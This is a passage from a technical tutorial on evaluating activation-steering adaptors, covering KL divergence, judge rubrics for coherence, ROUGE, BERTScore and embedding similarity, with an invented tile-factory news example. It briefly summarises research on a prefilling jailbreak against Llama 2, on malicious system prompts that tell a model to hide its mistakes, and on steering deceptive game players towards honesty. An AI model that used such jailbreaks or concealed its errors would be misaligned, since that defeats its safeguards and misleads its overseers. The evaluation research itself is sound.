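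Swapping P and Q gives 0.57 instead, so a study should state which direction it used. To score an adaptor, the evaluator runs the same text through the model with and without steering and averages the divergence over all positions.

KL divergence is sensitive and needs no judge, but it can't distinguish damage from successful steering. The large term in the table comes from "wonderful", the kind of word the news site asked for. The measure is therefore most useful on the unrelated prompts, such as the arithmetic questions. Even there, a high value may only mean that the model is now more likely to use harmless synonyms.

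*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to use KL divergence to reduce the side effects of steering, though as a training target rather than a test score. Its method, KL-then-steer, applies randomly chosen steering vectors to a model while it processes ordinary questions, and trains the model's weights to keep the steered output distribution close to the original model's unsteered one. Developers then steer the trained model in the usual way.

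In principle, this training could cancel the intended effect of steering as well. It didn't, and the researchers' explanation is that the training questions were ordinary ones, while the steering was meant for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They measured general quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with GPT-4 as the judge. One of their attacks put the start of a harmful answer into the model's mouth:

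| Llama 2 model | Steering strength | Success of the attack | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL training | 0 | 90% | 6.63 |
| After KL training | −0.5 | 88% | 6.43 |
| After KL training | −0.75 | 74% | 5.17 |

At the moderate strength, steering lowered the trained model's score by 0.20 points and the original model's by 0.48. At the high strength, the drops were 1.46 and 1.86 points, so the training removed only about a fifth of the damage when steering was strong enough to matter much for this attack.

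### What judges look for under the name of coherence

Most recent steering studies use a judge model to grade coherence. Even a perfectly reliable judge can only apply the definition of coherence in its instructions, and that definition differs between studies.

One widely used rubric scores answers from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the text isn't valid English, and 50 means the answer makes some sense but rambles. To score 100, an answer must show that the model understood the question and contain "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". The judge must ignore whether the answer is correct or logical. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) prints the rubric in full, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses nearly the same wording.

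The instructions conflict, because a hallucination is an invented fact and a judge can hardly spot one without considering what is correct. One judge might deduct points for hallucination from the summary in which the factory stays open, while another might pass it as wrong but coherent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) credits its coherence prompt to Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors (steering vectors for character traits) in 2025, but its version leaves out hallucinations and tells the judge to disregard factual accuracy. Studies that cite the same source can therefore measure different things, so each study needs to print the wording it used.

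The hallucination clause is also a problem when hallucination is the target property, because more effective steering can then lower the coherence score by definition. Hallucination was one of the six personas in the study by Izawa and colleagues, and Heyman and Vandeputte also steered towards it using Chen and colleagues' coherence judge. Heyman and Vandeputte did adjust the judge's instructions for another experiment, because the original instructions required proper English and would have penalised adaptors for making a model answer in other languages.

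Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, define coherence more narrowly, as fluency, structure and grammar. An invented example shows how far the definitions diverge. Asked for a two-sentence summary of the factory article, a steered model writes:

> Easterby's tile factory opened in 1962 and is famous for its cheerful floral designs. Visitors can tour the kilns every weekend, and children go free.

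The answer's English is faultless, so a judge scoring fluency, structure and grammar might give it 95. A judge using the rubric about understanding and hallucination might give it 30, because it isn't a summary and none of its details come from the article.

Herbster and colleagues' judge would probably have scored it below 25, because their scoring guide adds relevance to the definition and puts off-topic answers in the lowest band, from 1 to 24. *Model vs. User* (2026) includes a rubric adapted from theirs, whose hints for that band include gibberish, not responding to the question, and repeating a phrase more than three or four times.

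Other studies draw the line elsewhere. *HumaniBench*, a set of tests for models that handle both images and text, defines coherence as ideas that follow from one another without contradiction, and tolerates small grammatical errors. Consider a second answer, "Factory shut 30 June, 240 job gone, energy cost double. Union no warning, meet manager Thursday. Council promise course." Read literally, the definitions might lead to scores like these:

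| Definition of coherence | Factory tour | Broken English |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the question, no hallucination or confusion | 30 | 80 |
| Fluency, structure and grammar only | 95 | 35 |
| The same, with off-topic answers in the lowest band | 15 | 35 |
| Ideas connect and don't contradict each other | 90 | 70 |

If one adaptor tends to produce answers like the factory tour and another produces broken English, the choice of rubric determines which one scores higher.

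Scoring coherence by consistency of tone requires care when an adaptor changes tone. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reserves its top score for answers with consistent tone and messaging throughout. The good cheerful summary, which starts brightly and then reports that the union had no warning, could lose points for the change of tone that keeps it truthful.

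A broad rubric is useful as a quick filter because many kinds of failure lower its score. It is less useful for diagnosis, since a drop from 90 to 60 could mean bad grammar, a missed question or an invented fact. To find out what an adaptor damages, it is better to define fluency and coherence narrowly for the judge and score other qualities separately, as *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) did with relevance.

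Studies also disagree on what counts as a good score. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes steered coherence of around 60–70 as relatively high. Herbster and colleagues accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of their baseline's coherence, which meant a score of about 85. Different rubrics and judges could account for much of that gap, so readers need the unsteered model's score to interpret the steered model's.

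### Several measures in one study

Herbster and colleagues used most of these measures together. They tested whether steering could restore good behaviour in a model with a malicious system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). One kind of malicious prompt, tested in 112 scenarios, told the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The other, tested in 40 scenarios, made the model dismissive towards people in distress. They ran both sets on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. The baseline for coherence was the same model without steering, given a system prompt to be honest or compassionate.

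All three of their adaptors used the same direction, which came from a classifier they trained to separate activations from good and bad answers. The classifier also gave a boundary between the two along that direction. The fixed adaptor shifts every token's activation by the same amount. The target adaptor moves only activations on the bad side of the boundary, all to one chosen point on the good side. The mirror adaptor also moves only those activations, by an amount proportional to their distance from the boundary; at strength 1, each lands equally far on the other side.

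Suppose the boundary is at 0 and three tokens lie at −3, −0.5 and 4. A fixed push of 5 moves them to 2, 4.5 and 9, so even the token at 4, which needed no correction, moves by 5. Moving only the tokens below 0 to a target of 5 gives 5, 5 and 4. Mirroring those two tokens across the boundary instead gives 3, 0.5 and 4.

For each adaptor, the researchers searched over layers and strengths for the setting that produced the most honesty or compassion while still meeting the 90% rule. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded the target property and coherence from 0 to 100. The table shows Llama's results, including the change in its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Without steering, Llama scored 82.2 on that exam.

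| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU change | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | | 81 | 94 | |
| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | | 25 | 88 | |
| Fixed adaptor | 75 | 89 | −13 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Target adaptor | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Mirror adaptor | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

All three adaptors recovered much of the target property and passed the coherence rule. But the rule is lenient. With a baseline of 95, the threshold is an average of 85.5, so an adaptor would just pass if it turned one answer in ten into gibberish scoring 0 and left the rest as good as before. An evaluator who adopts the rule should also report the share of answers that score below some floor, such as 50. The reported scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best settings from the same sweeps that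 produced them.

The second row suggests that the coherence judge scored more than the quality of the language. The unsteered model scored 88 under the dismissive prompt and 94 under the compassionate one, so steering damage to its grammar can't explain the lower score. The judge may have marked down curt replies for failing to address the question. If so, some of the coherence that an adaptor appears to preserve could be compassion, which is already scored separately.

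To measure cross-entropy, they used the remedy described earlier. The unsteered model scored each steered answer under the prompt that asked for good behaviour, and they compared the result with the cross-entropy of its own answers. On Llama, cross-entropy for the target and mirror adaptors was lowest near the chosen strengths, which supported the judge's scores. The fixed adaptor showed the same pattern for compassion, but for honesty its cross-entropy rose at high strengths.

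On Qwen, the target and mirror adaptors' cross-entropy stayed well above the baseline, although the judge scored their answers 92 to 95 for coherence. For honesty, their cross-entropy was close to that of the malicious answers. These adaptors raised the honesty score only to 66 and 54, and an evasive answer is improbable under a prompt requiring honesty, even if it is well written. The high cross-entropy may therefore reflect weak efficacy rather than bad English.

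The researchers calculated cross-entropy over only the first 50 tokens, so that long and short answers were comparable. The measure therefore misses any problems later in an answer. At high strengths, the fixed adaptor lengthened Llama's compassionate answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, so the measure covered only about a twentieth of the text.

Counting repeated wording helped detect some of the damage in later turns. In five-turn conversations about concealed mistakes, coherence stayed close to the honest baseline with all three adaptors, but replies with the fixed adaptor reused far more earlier wording than those with the mirror adaptor. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-word sequences within the fixed adaptor's replies rose from about 4% to 18%, and their coherence also declined. Some repetition between turns is normal, as it grows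 in any conversation even without steering.

The MMLU columns show that a steered model can write readable text and still lose general ability. On Llama, steering for honesty with the target adaptor kept coherence at 87 but lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. The researchers found that the activations for neutral text often lay on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, so the adaptor kept correcting tokens unrelated to honesty. On Qwen, the same adaptor lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points.

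A third experiment, which steered Llama away from abusive replies, showed an even sharper contrast. At strength 3, the fixed adaptor scored 90.5 for coherence, compared with 93.5 for the baseline. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares answers to general requests with the unsteered model's, and a 50% win rate would mean no loss. The adaptor won only 6% at the same strength. The two tests used slightly different steering layers, but the coherence score alone would have given little indication of such a large drop.

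Izawa and colleagues found the reverse on both of their models, where MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. Neither the exam nor a reading of the answers for fluency can replace the other.

Undetected damage to a model can also make steering look more effective than it is. Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty vector in a version of *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by lying to the other players. When both impostors were steered towards honesty, the other players' share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target adaptor and to 80% with the mirror adaptor. Impostors would also lose more often if steering made them worse at the game, so the researchers left out the fixed adaptor, which they knew weakened the model. But they ran the game on Llama, where steering for honesty with the target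 adaptor had lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. Weaker play may therefore explain some of the rise to 95%, and the mirror adaptor's result is more reliable evidence that honesty made the difference.

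## Measuring similarity of meaning

The factory-tour answer was in faultless English but contained nothing from the article. To detect this kind of failure, a measure has to compare the answer with another text, such as the unsteered answer or a human-written summary. The usual automatic measures are ROUGE, which counts shared words, BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, and embedding similarity, which compares the texts as a whole.

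### Counting shared words with ROUGE

Lin (2004) designed ROUGE to compare a machine-written summary with ideal summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences they share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps.

Take this reference sentence, which has 14 words:

> The tile factory will close on 30 June with the loss of 240 jobs.

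The good cheerful summary opens with a sentence of 22 words:

> Help is on its way for the 240 people who will lose their jobs when Easterby's tile factory closes on 30 June.

The two share nine words ("the", "tile", "factory", "will", "on", "30", "June", "240" and "jobs"). Precision is the share of the new sentence's words that match, 9 ÷ 22 or 0.41. Recall is the share of the reference's words that match, 9 ÷ 14 or 0.64. Studies often report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.50 here. "Close" and "closes" count as different words unless the evaluator first reduces words to their stems.

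### Comparing whole texts with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, typically of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Its developers train it to give similar texts nearby vectors. It is separate from the steered model, and its vectors are unrelated to the activations that the adaptor changes.

The evaluator embeds both texts and computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

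cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with the unsteered summary at (3, 4) and the steered one at (4, 3). The top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Compared with the unsteered summary, a text at (4, −3) would score 0, and a text at (6, 8) would score 1 because only direction matters.

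### Matching words by meaning with BERTScore

Measures that count shared words handle paraphrase badly. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". Two older overlap measures scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore gives every token its own vector, taken from a language model such as BERT, so the vector depends on the surrounding words. It computes the cosine between each token of the answer and each token of the reference, and every token keeps its best match. Suppose the reference is "tile factory closes", the answer is "plant closes", and the cosines are these:

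| | tile | factory | closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| closes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The answer's two tokens have best matches of 0.8 and 0.9, so precision is 0.85. The reference's three tokens have best matches of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, so recall is 0.70. F1 is 0.77. Recall is lower because the answer has no good match for "tile". In general, omissions lower recall and additions lower precision, so reporting both is useful when an adaptor might drop content.

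Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and its scores matched human ratings more closely than those of existing measures. In those tasks, though, the output isn't meant to differ in tone from the reference.

### Making a raw score readable

A cosine of 0.81 means little by itself, because unrelated texts rarely score 0. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) paired sentences at random and still got an average embedding similarity of 0.609 on titles of papers and news stories, and 0.863 on reviews. At the other end, two good answers to one prompt rarely score 1. The second unsteered sample from the comparison set-up gives a realistic upper limit, and the evaluator can rescale between the two:

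R = (steered-to-unsteered − unrelated) ÷ (unsteered-to-unsteered − unrelated)

Suppose that steered and unsteered summaries of the same article have an average cosine of 0.81. Two unsteered summaries of the same article average 0.86, and unsteered summaries of different articles average 0.20. Then

R = (0.81 − 0.20) ÷ (0.86 − 0.20) = 0.61 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.92

The steered summaries keep about 92% of the similarity that a fresh unsteered summary would have. R would still be 0.92 if another embedding model gave 0.93, 0.95 and 0.70 for the same texts, even though those figures look much better.

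Zhang and colleagues rescale BERTScore more simply. They average the score over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then report (score − b) ÷ (1 − b). Applied to the constructed cosines, this gives 0.61 ÷ 0.80, or 0.76. Most of the gap between 0.76 and 1 is the model's ordinary variation, so it would be a mistake to conclude that steering lost nearly a quarter of the meaning.

R never changes the ranking of adaptors tested on the same model and prompts. It can change the ranking of adaptors tested on different base models, and it should, because some models vary more between samples than others.

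The unrelated texts should be unsteered answers to other prompts of the same kind. If the evaluator compared news summaries with poems, the shared format of two summaries would count as shared meaning. R also becomes unstable for open-ended requests. If the average cosine is only 0.30 between two unsteered suggestions for a boat's name and 0.20 between unrelated answers, an error of 0.02 in the cosine for steered answers shifts R by 0.2. In the factory example, the same error would shift R by 0.03. Averaging the cosines over all prompts before dividing helps a little, but the gap between related and unrelated answers remains small for such requests.

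### What the scores miss

Rescaling cannot recover a difference that the underlying score never registered. Here are the ROUGE scores (F1) of four sentences against the one about the tile factory:

| Sentence compared | What changed | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "The tile factory will not close on 30 June with the loss of 240 jobs." | The meaning is reversed | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
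| "The tile factory will close on 30 June with the loss of 24 jobs." | The number is wrong | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| "Help is on its way for the 240 people who will lose their jobs when Easterby's tile factory closes on 30 June." | The tone, as requested | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The only steered sentence that the news site could publish ranks last on this score, while an adaptor that did nothing would rank first. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) noted the same problem with embedding similarity. The score therefore needs to be reported with a measure of efficacy.

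Embeddings should capture meaning better than word counts do, and they generally do with paraphrases, but they can miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) took a long sentence about grant funding and changed "may be available" to "may very well be available". The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.96, and negating one version raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation, even though developers now use embedding similarity to score whether a model's answers are correct.

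Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working safety check that compared an instruction with its rewritten version and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. The check passed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, as well as all 15 faithful ones. One of the broken rewrites changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and still had a cosine similarity of 0.96. No better threshold was available, because the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely. Changed quantities and weakened obligations ("must" to "should") were the hardest to detect. In one of the two test collections, every weakened instruction scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did.

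According to Frias, embeddings score a reversed instruction as closer to the original than a faithful paraphrase because they respond strongly to shared wording. People reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest embedding set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score in roughly 79–90% of comparisons, while the one in the audited system was near chance. Some embeddings therefore do contain information about the reversal, but shared wording usually outweighs it. Putting a strong embedding model into the safety check still left the check at chance. The audit was small, with ten pairs in each cell of the matched design and one annotator, and its texts were short software and clinical instructions rather than summaries.

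Embedding models also struggle to tell numbers apart. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers gave an investor a stake of 20% or 5%. Thirteen embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and older designs 51%. Some models did much better with short numbers, reaching at best 74% on numbers such as 0.8, but accuracy on four-digit numbers was about chance.

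Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found similar problems with physical quantities. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because of the shared ".5". Across 24 models, the embeddings ordered such comparisons correctly 68% of the time on average, and the best model reached 75%. Newer and larger models weren't clearly better. They also trained a formula to reweight the numbers in each vector, in case cosine similarity was missing useful information, but this raised the average only slightly.

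An evaluator can check a chosen measure in an afternoon by testing whether changes in meaning lower its score more than harmless edits do. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) has a good design for this. It adds the same number of tokens to a sentence with a negation as with a harmless insertion, so only their content can explain a difference in scores. The news site could do the same with 50 of its unsteered summaries, and also change one number in each. If the negations and changed numbers lower the score no more than the harmless insertions, a high R is no evidence that the facts survived steering. It is best to test the edits in whole summaries rather than single sentences, because one wrong word affects the score less in a longer text.

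### Remedies from research on style transfer

Researchers in text style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style, faced these problems years before activation steering existed. They usually score a rewrite for style, fluency and content preservation, meaning how much of the original content remains. Content preservation is hard to measure without penalising the change in style.

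In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) replaced style words with a placeholder in both the original text and its rewrite before comparing them. To find the style words, they trained a simple classifier to tell positive restaurant and business reviews from negative ones, and collected the words that influenced it most, such as "horrible" and "marvelous". For example, "the girls up front incompetent" and its rewrite, "the girls up front are amazing", become nearly identical once "incompetent" and "amazing" are masked. Masking raised the agreement among human ratings of content from 0.17 to 0.30, which is still low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best automatic measure on masked text, which calculates how far the words of one text must move in embedding space to become the words of the other, had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings.

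The method assumes that style words and content words don't overlap, but in the factory article they often do. A list of sentiment words may well include "loss" and "gain", and masking both makes "with the loss of 240 jobs" identical to "with the gain of 240 jobs". The measure would then give a perfect score to the sort of invention that a cheerful adaptor tends to produce. Mir and colleagues kept their word list short to reduce the risk of masking content, but a shorter list leaves more of the style in place. Masking also doesn't remove changes of tone that come from sentence structure or emphasis.

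Comparing the steered answer with a prompted one is a more general remedy, and the evaluator can still rescale the scores by using the similarity between two prompted answers as the upper limit. But a test in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) suggests that removing the penalty for tone does not enable the measure to detect errors.

Pauli and colleagues built 500 rewrites designed to separate style from content. Each source sentence had one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained a deliberate error. One source reads "President of China lunches with Brazilian President." The faithful rewrite has the two presidents strengthening important ties over lunch, and the faulty one replaces the Brazilian president with "the Brazilian first lady". People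 rated how well each rewrite preserved the content, and the researchers calculated how closely each measure followed those ratings. For comparison, they did the same with the ordinary output of style-transfer systems. BLEU in the table is another measure of word overlap, borrowed from machine translation.

| Measure | Correlation on ordinary output | On rewrites with planted errors | On the sentiment rewrites among them |
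|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.82 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.38 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| Judge model told the requested style | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On ordinary output, BERTScore looks slightly better than the judge model, Llama 3 70B. The researchers suspect this is because successful rewrites in that data happen to stay close to their sources. On the planted errors, the similarity measures had almost no relation to human ratings, and on sentiment they were actively misleading. That test set is deliberately hard, because its faulty rewrites are the ones that stay close to the source. Similarity scores will do better when an adaptor's bad answers differ more from the source than its good ones, which will often happen, but an evaluator can't know in advance which case applies.

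For the sentiment rewrites, the test also included reference rewrites in the target style, which serve the same purpose as the prompted answer. Comparing with these instead of the source moved BERTScore's correlation with human ratings from −0.38 to −0.02 and the cosine's from −0.50 to −0.11. This largely removed the bias against a change of tone, but left neither score with a detectable relation to human ratings. One reason is that most good rewrites differ greatly from any particular reference. Comparing with several prompted answers would probably help. This part of the test contained only 50 rewrites.

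Pauli and colleagues also tried a measure that takes the requested style into account without asking for a verdict. A language model computes the probability of each token of the rewrite under three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, and repeat it. The measure keeps the highest of the three probabilities for each token and averages their logarithms:

C = (1/n) × Σ ln max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

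A cheerful word is probable under the first instruction and a copied word under the third, so neither lowers the score much. "First lady" is improbable under all the instructions, so it lowers the score more. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the score's correlation on the planted errors was 0.57, far higher than that of the similarity measures. On the sentiment rewrites it was only 0.09, no better than chance, so the score is a poor choice for the cheerful adaptor. The judge model did well on every style, but it also needs to be checked.

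When content and style are scored separately, the way the scores are combined can change which system ranks higher. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) surveyed 23 style-transfer papers and tested ways of combining scores on a task of changing the formality of sentences. A system that copied its input scored 80.1 for similarity and 5.2 for style. The paper then added a baseline that copied some inputs and answered the rest with random sentences in the target style. When each score was averaged over the whole test set before the scores were combined, this baseline got 58.9, just ahead of two real systems at 58.7 and 58.5. When similarity, style and fluency were multiplied for each sentence and then averaged, the baseline got 7.3 and the real systems got 20.0 and 18.6. The baseline scored so low because hardly any of its sentences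 had both the input's content and the target style.

Krishna and colleagues left sentiment out of their tests because they think a style change should keep the meaning, and turning a negative sentence positive changes it. That objection applies to much of activation steering. Separate scores for style and content make sense for an adaptor that simplifies language. With the cheerful adaptor, however, some of the content is bad news, and a separate content score can't be used to determine how much of it the site is willing to play down.

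### How the scores behave on steered summaries

Braun and colleagues used ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore to compare each steered summary with a human-written reference. They tested thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised messenger chats in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten, usually with 250 texts per setting and eleven steering strengths. The researchers also measured fluency with perplexity and Distinct-2, and sentiment, toxicity and readability with a mixture of word lists and trained classifiers.

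The researchers measured topic with separate scores, using a topic model that represents a topic as a weighted list of words that tend to occur together. The first score is the share of that list, by weight, that appears in the summary after words are reduced to their dictionary forms. The second is the share of the summary's tokens that match the topic's top words. The third is the topic model's estimate of how much of the summary belongs to the topic. On the smallest Llama model, this estimate rose from 0.16 without steering to 0.21 at strength 1 and 0.39 at strength 2.

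On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all three topic scores rose as steering strength increased to 2, then fell at strength 5 as the text broke down. A moderate topic score can therefore come from gentle steering or from steering so strong that the summary is no longer coherent. The scores also depend only on vocabulary, so a summary that keeps repeating topic words can look well focused. Such repetition may account for some of the rise to 0.39, since small models lost quality sooner than large ones.

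The main alternative to steering that Braun and colleagues tested was prompting. On the smallest Llama model, average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1. It rose to 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism, 0.20 with steering at strength 1, and 0.79 with steering at strength 2. On larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, and prompting hardly affected quality on any of the models. Asking for a particular sentiment slightly lowered the similarity scores, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the references' neutral tone. As with steering, the scores penalized an intended change.

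Combining prompting with steering gave the best balance. With an encouraging prompt, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters reached a sentiment of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The combination also made the damage worse at strengths above about 1, so its advantage is that it needs less steering. Switching steering off at tokens whose activations were already beyond the average positive example reduced both the damage and the effect.

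ROUGE and BERTScore similarity scores barely changed at low steering strengths. With sentiment steering on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they were stable from −1.5 to 1.5 and fell steadily outside that range. With toxicity steering, they fell substantially at strengths above 1. Across all the models, quality was much worse at strengths beyond about 2 in either direction, though it declined less in larger models.

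To check the automatic scores, Braun and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-5 mini, rate 250 summaries at each strength for faithfulness, fluency and simplicity. The judged simplicity rose and fell with the strength, so these summaries were evidently steered for readability. Here are the results for steering towards simpler language:

| Strength | Faithfulness (judge) | BERTScore | Fluency (judge) | Distinct-2 |
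|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The researchers concluded that the automatic scores correlate strongly with the judge's ratings. This is true over the full range of steering strengths, but the match is looser at low strengths. Between strengths 0 and 1, BERTScore fell by 0.06, about 18% of its total drop, while judged faithfulness fell by 0.01, about 2% of its total drop. Judged simplicity rose from 0.80 to 0.92 over the same range, so the early drop in BERTScore probably reflects plainer wording. The figures are also averages over 250 summaries, so they show that BERTScore falls when summaries get worse in general, but not whether a low score identifies the particular summaries that contain errors.

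The similarity scores seem to respond mainly to the repetition that appears at high steering strengths, and much less to the invented facts that appear at lower strengths. In the hand check of 25 summaries per setting, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model contradicted its source once without steering, three times with negative sentiment steering at strength 1.5, and four times with positive steering at the same strength. Its ROUGE and BERTScore results were flat over that range. Counts this small could easily be chance, but the smallest Llama model showed the same pattern with larger numbers. A summary in which Finnair is praised shares most of its names, places and events with one in which Finnair is criticized, and only checking each claim against the article would tell them apart.

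## Checking that the answer keeps to the question, the source and the conversation

An evaluator or a judge model has to compare the answer with the prompt to catch an invented fact or a missed question. A prompt can contain a question, a source text and the earlier turns of a conversation. Steering can make an answer stray from any one of these while it still keeps to the others, so each needs a separate check.

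### Relevance to the question

Relevance rubrics differ in how much of the request an answer has to match. AxBench, a widely used benchmark for steering, has the judge score only whether the answer's topic is related to the request, from 0 to 2, regardless of grammar or usefulness. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, include that rubric and a stricter one that scores format, topic and intent from 0 to 100. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, define relevance as keeping to the topic of the query, and deduct points for digressions and hallucinations.

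A judge might apply the three definitions like this to answers from the cheerful adaptor, when the request was for a summary of the factory article:

| Answer | Topic only (0–2) | Format, topic and intent (0–100) | Topic, less hallucinations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a sunny day by the river in Easterby | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Tours of the tile factory and its floral designs | 2 | 15 | 20 |
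| A summary in which the factory stays open | 2 | 95 | 50 |

The topic-only rubric passes the factory tour, even though it isn't a summary. The rubric with deductions for hallucinations gives the third answer a middling score, which doesn't show whether the model missed the question or got a fact wrong. The middle definition suits the news site best, because it fails the tour and leaves false statements to a separate check against the article.

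The stricter rubric also includes an instruction not to count strong expression of the target property as drift. Otherwise, a judge might treat a cheerful report of a closure as off task, and relevance scores would fall whenever steering succeeded. Careful wording can't remove the conflict between steering and relevance when the target property is itself a topic, because an adaptor that makes the model mention islands in every answer will take some answers off the question. In a study by Xenos and colleagues, 23 people rated answers steered towards ten concepts, including fishing, dog training and islands. They found the unsteered answer more relevant than the one from the paper's own adaptor on 41% of instructions, and more fluent on 33%.

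That study also kept the two scores separate. Raters first saw the answer alone and scored its English, then saw the instruction and scored relevance, and they could not go back. With a judge model, separate calls have the same effect as long as the fluency call leaves out the instruction.

Scoring fluency and relevance separately is useful because garbled text and off-topic text may need different fixes. Garbled text usually means the steering is too strong. Fluent text on the wrong subject may mean the steering vector has picked up a topic from its training examples. Xenos and colleagues deliberately produced this fault by building vectors from examples of which about 90% came from one cluster of topics. The vector made from average activations had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the direction of that topic. Its AxBench score, which combines the target concept, relevance and fluency, was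 0.31, compared with 0.57 when the topics were balanced. Reducing the strength of such a vector would weaken the intended effect along with the fault.

### Fifty behaviours and twenty strengths

Bas and Novak measured relevance across an unusually wide range of target properties. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as talking like a pirate, being extraverted, deceiving people, writing in capitals and imitating Marie Curie. Each vector was a difference in means from 200 examples. GPT-4.1 scored trait expression, coherence and relevance in separate calls, from 0 to 100. The paper's later version has the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*

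Average relevance was 44.0 with steering. When prompted to adopt the behaviour, the same Llama model scored 78.6 and a GPT-4 model scored 82.4. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

Bas and Novak conclude that steered models often lose track of the user's request and turn entirely to the target behaviour. The average scores fit that explanation, but they fit a simpler one at least as well, in which many steered answers are gibberish and the rest keep to the question. Suppose 45 of every 100 steered answers are gibberish and score 0 for both relevance and coherence, while the other 55 score 80 for relevance and 88 for coherence, much like the prompted answers. The averages would then be 44.0 and 48.4, almost exactly the published figures.

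Relevance and coherence fell by nearly the same proportion. If the model had mostly written good English about the wrong thing, relevance should have fallen much further than coherence. This is not conclusive, because the two definitions overlap. The coherence judge scored consistency and fluency "given the preceding context", so it may have taken points off for leaving the subject, even though relevance was scored in a separate call.

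A count of answers by type would settle the matter. Here are two invented adaptors, each tested on 100 prompts:

| | Adaptor A | Adaptor B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and relevant | 55 | 55 |
| Coherent but off the question | 2 | 40 |
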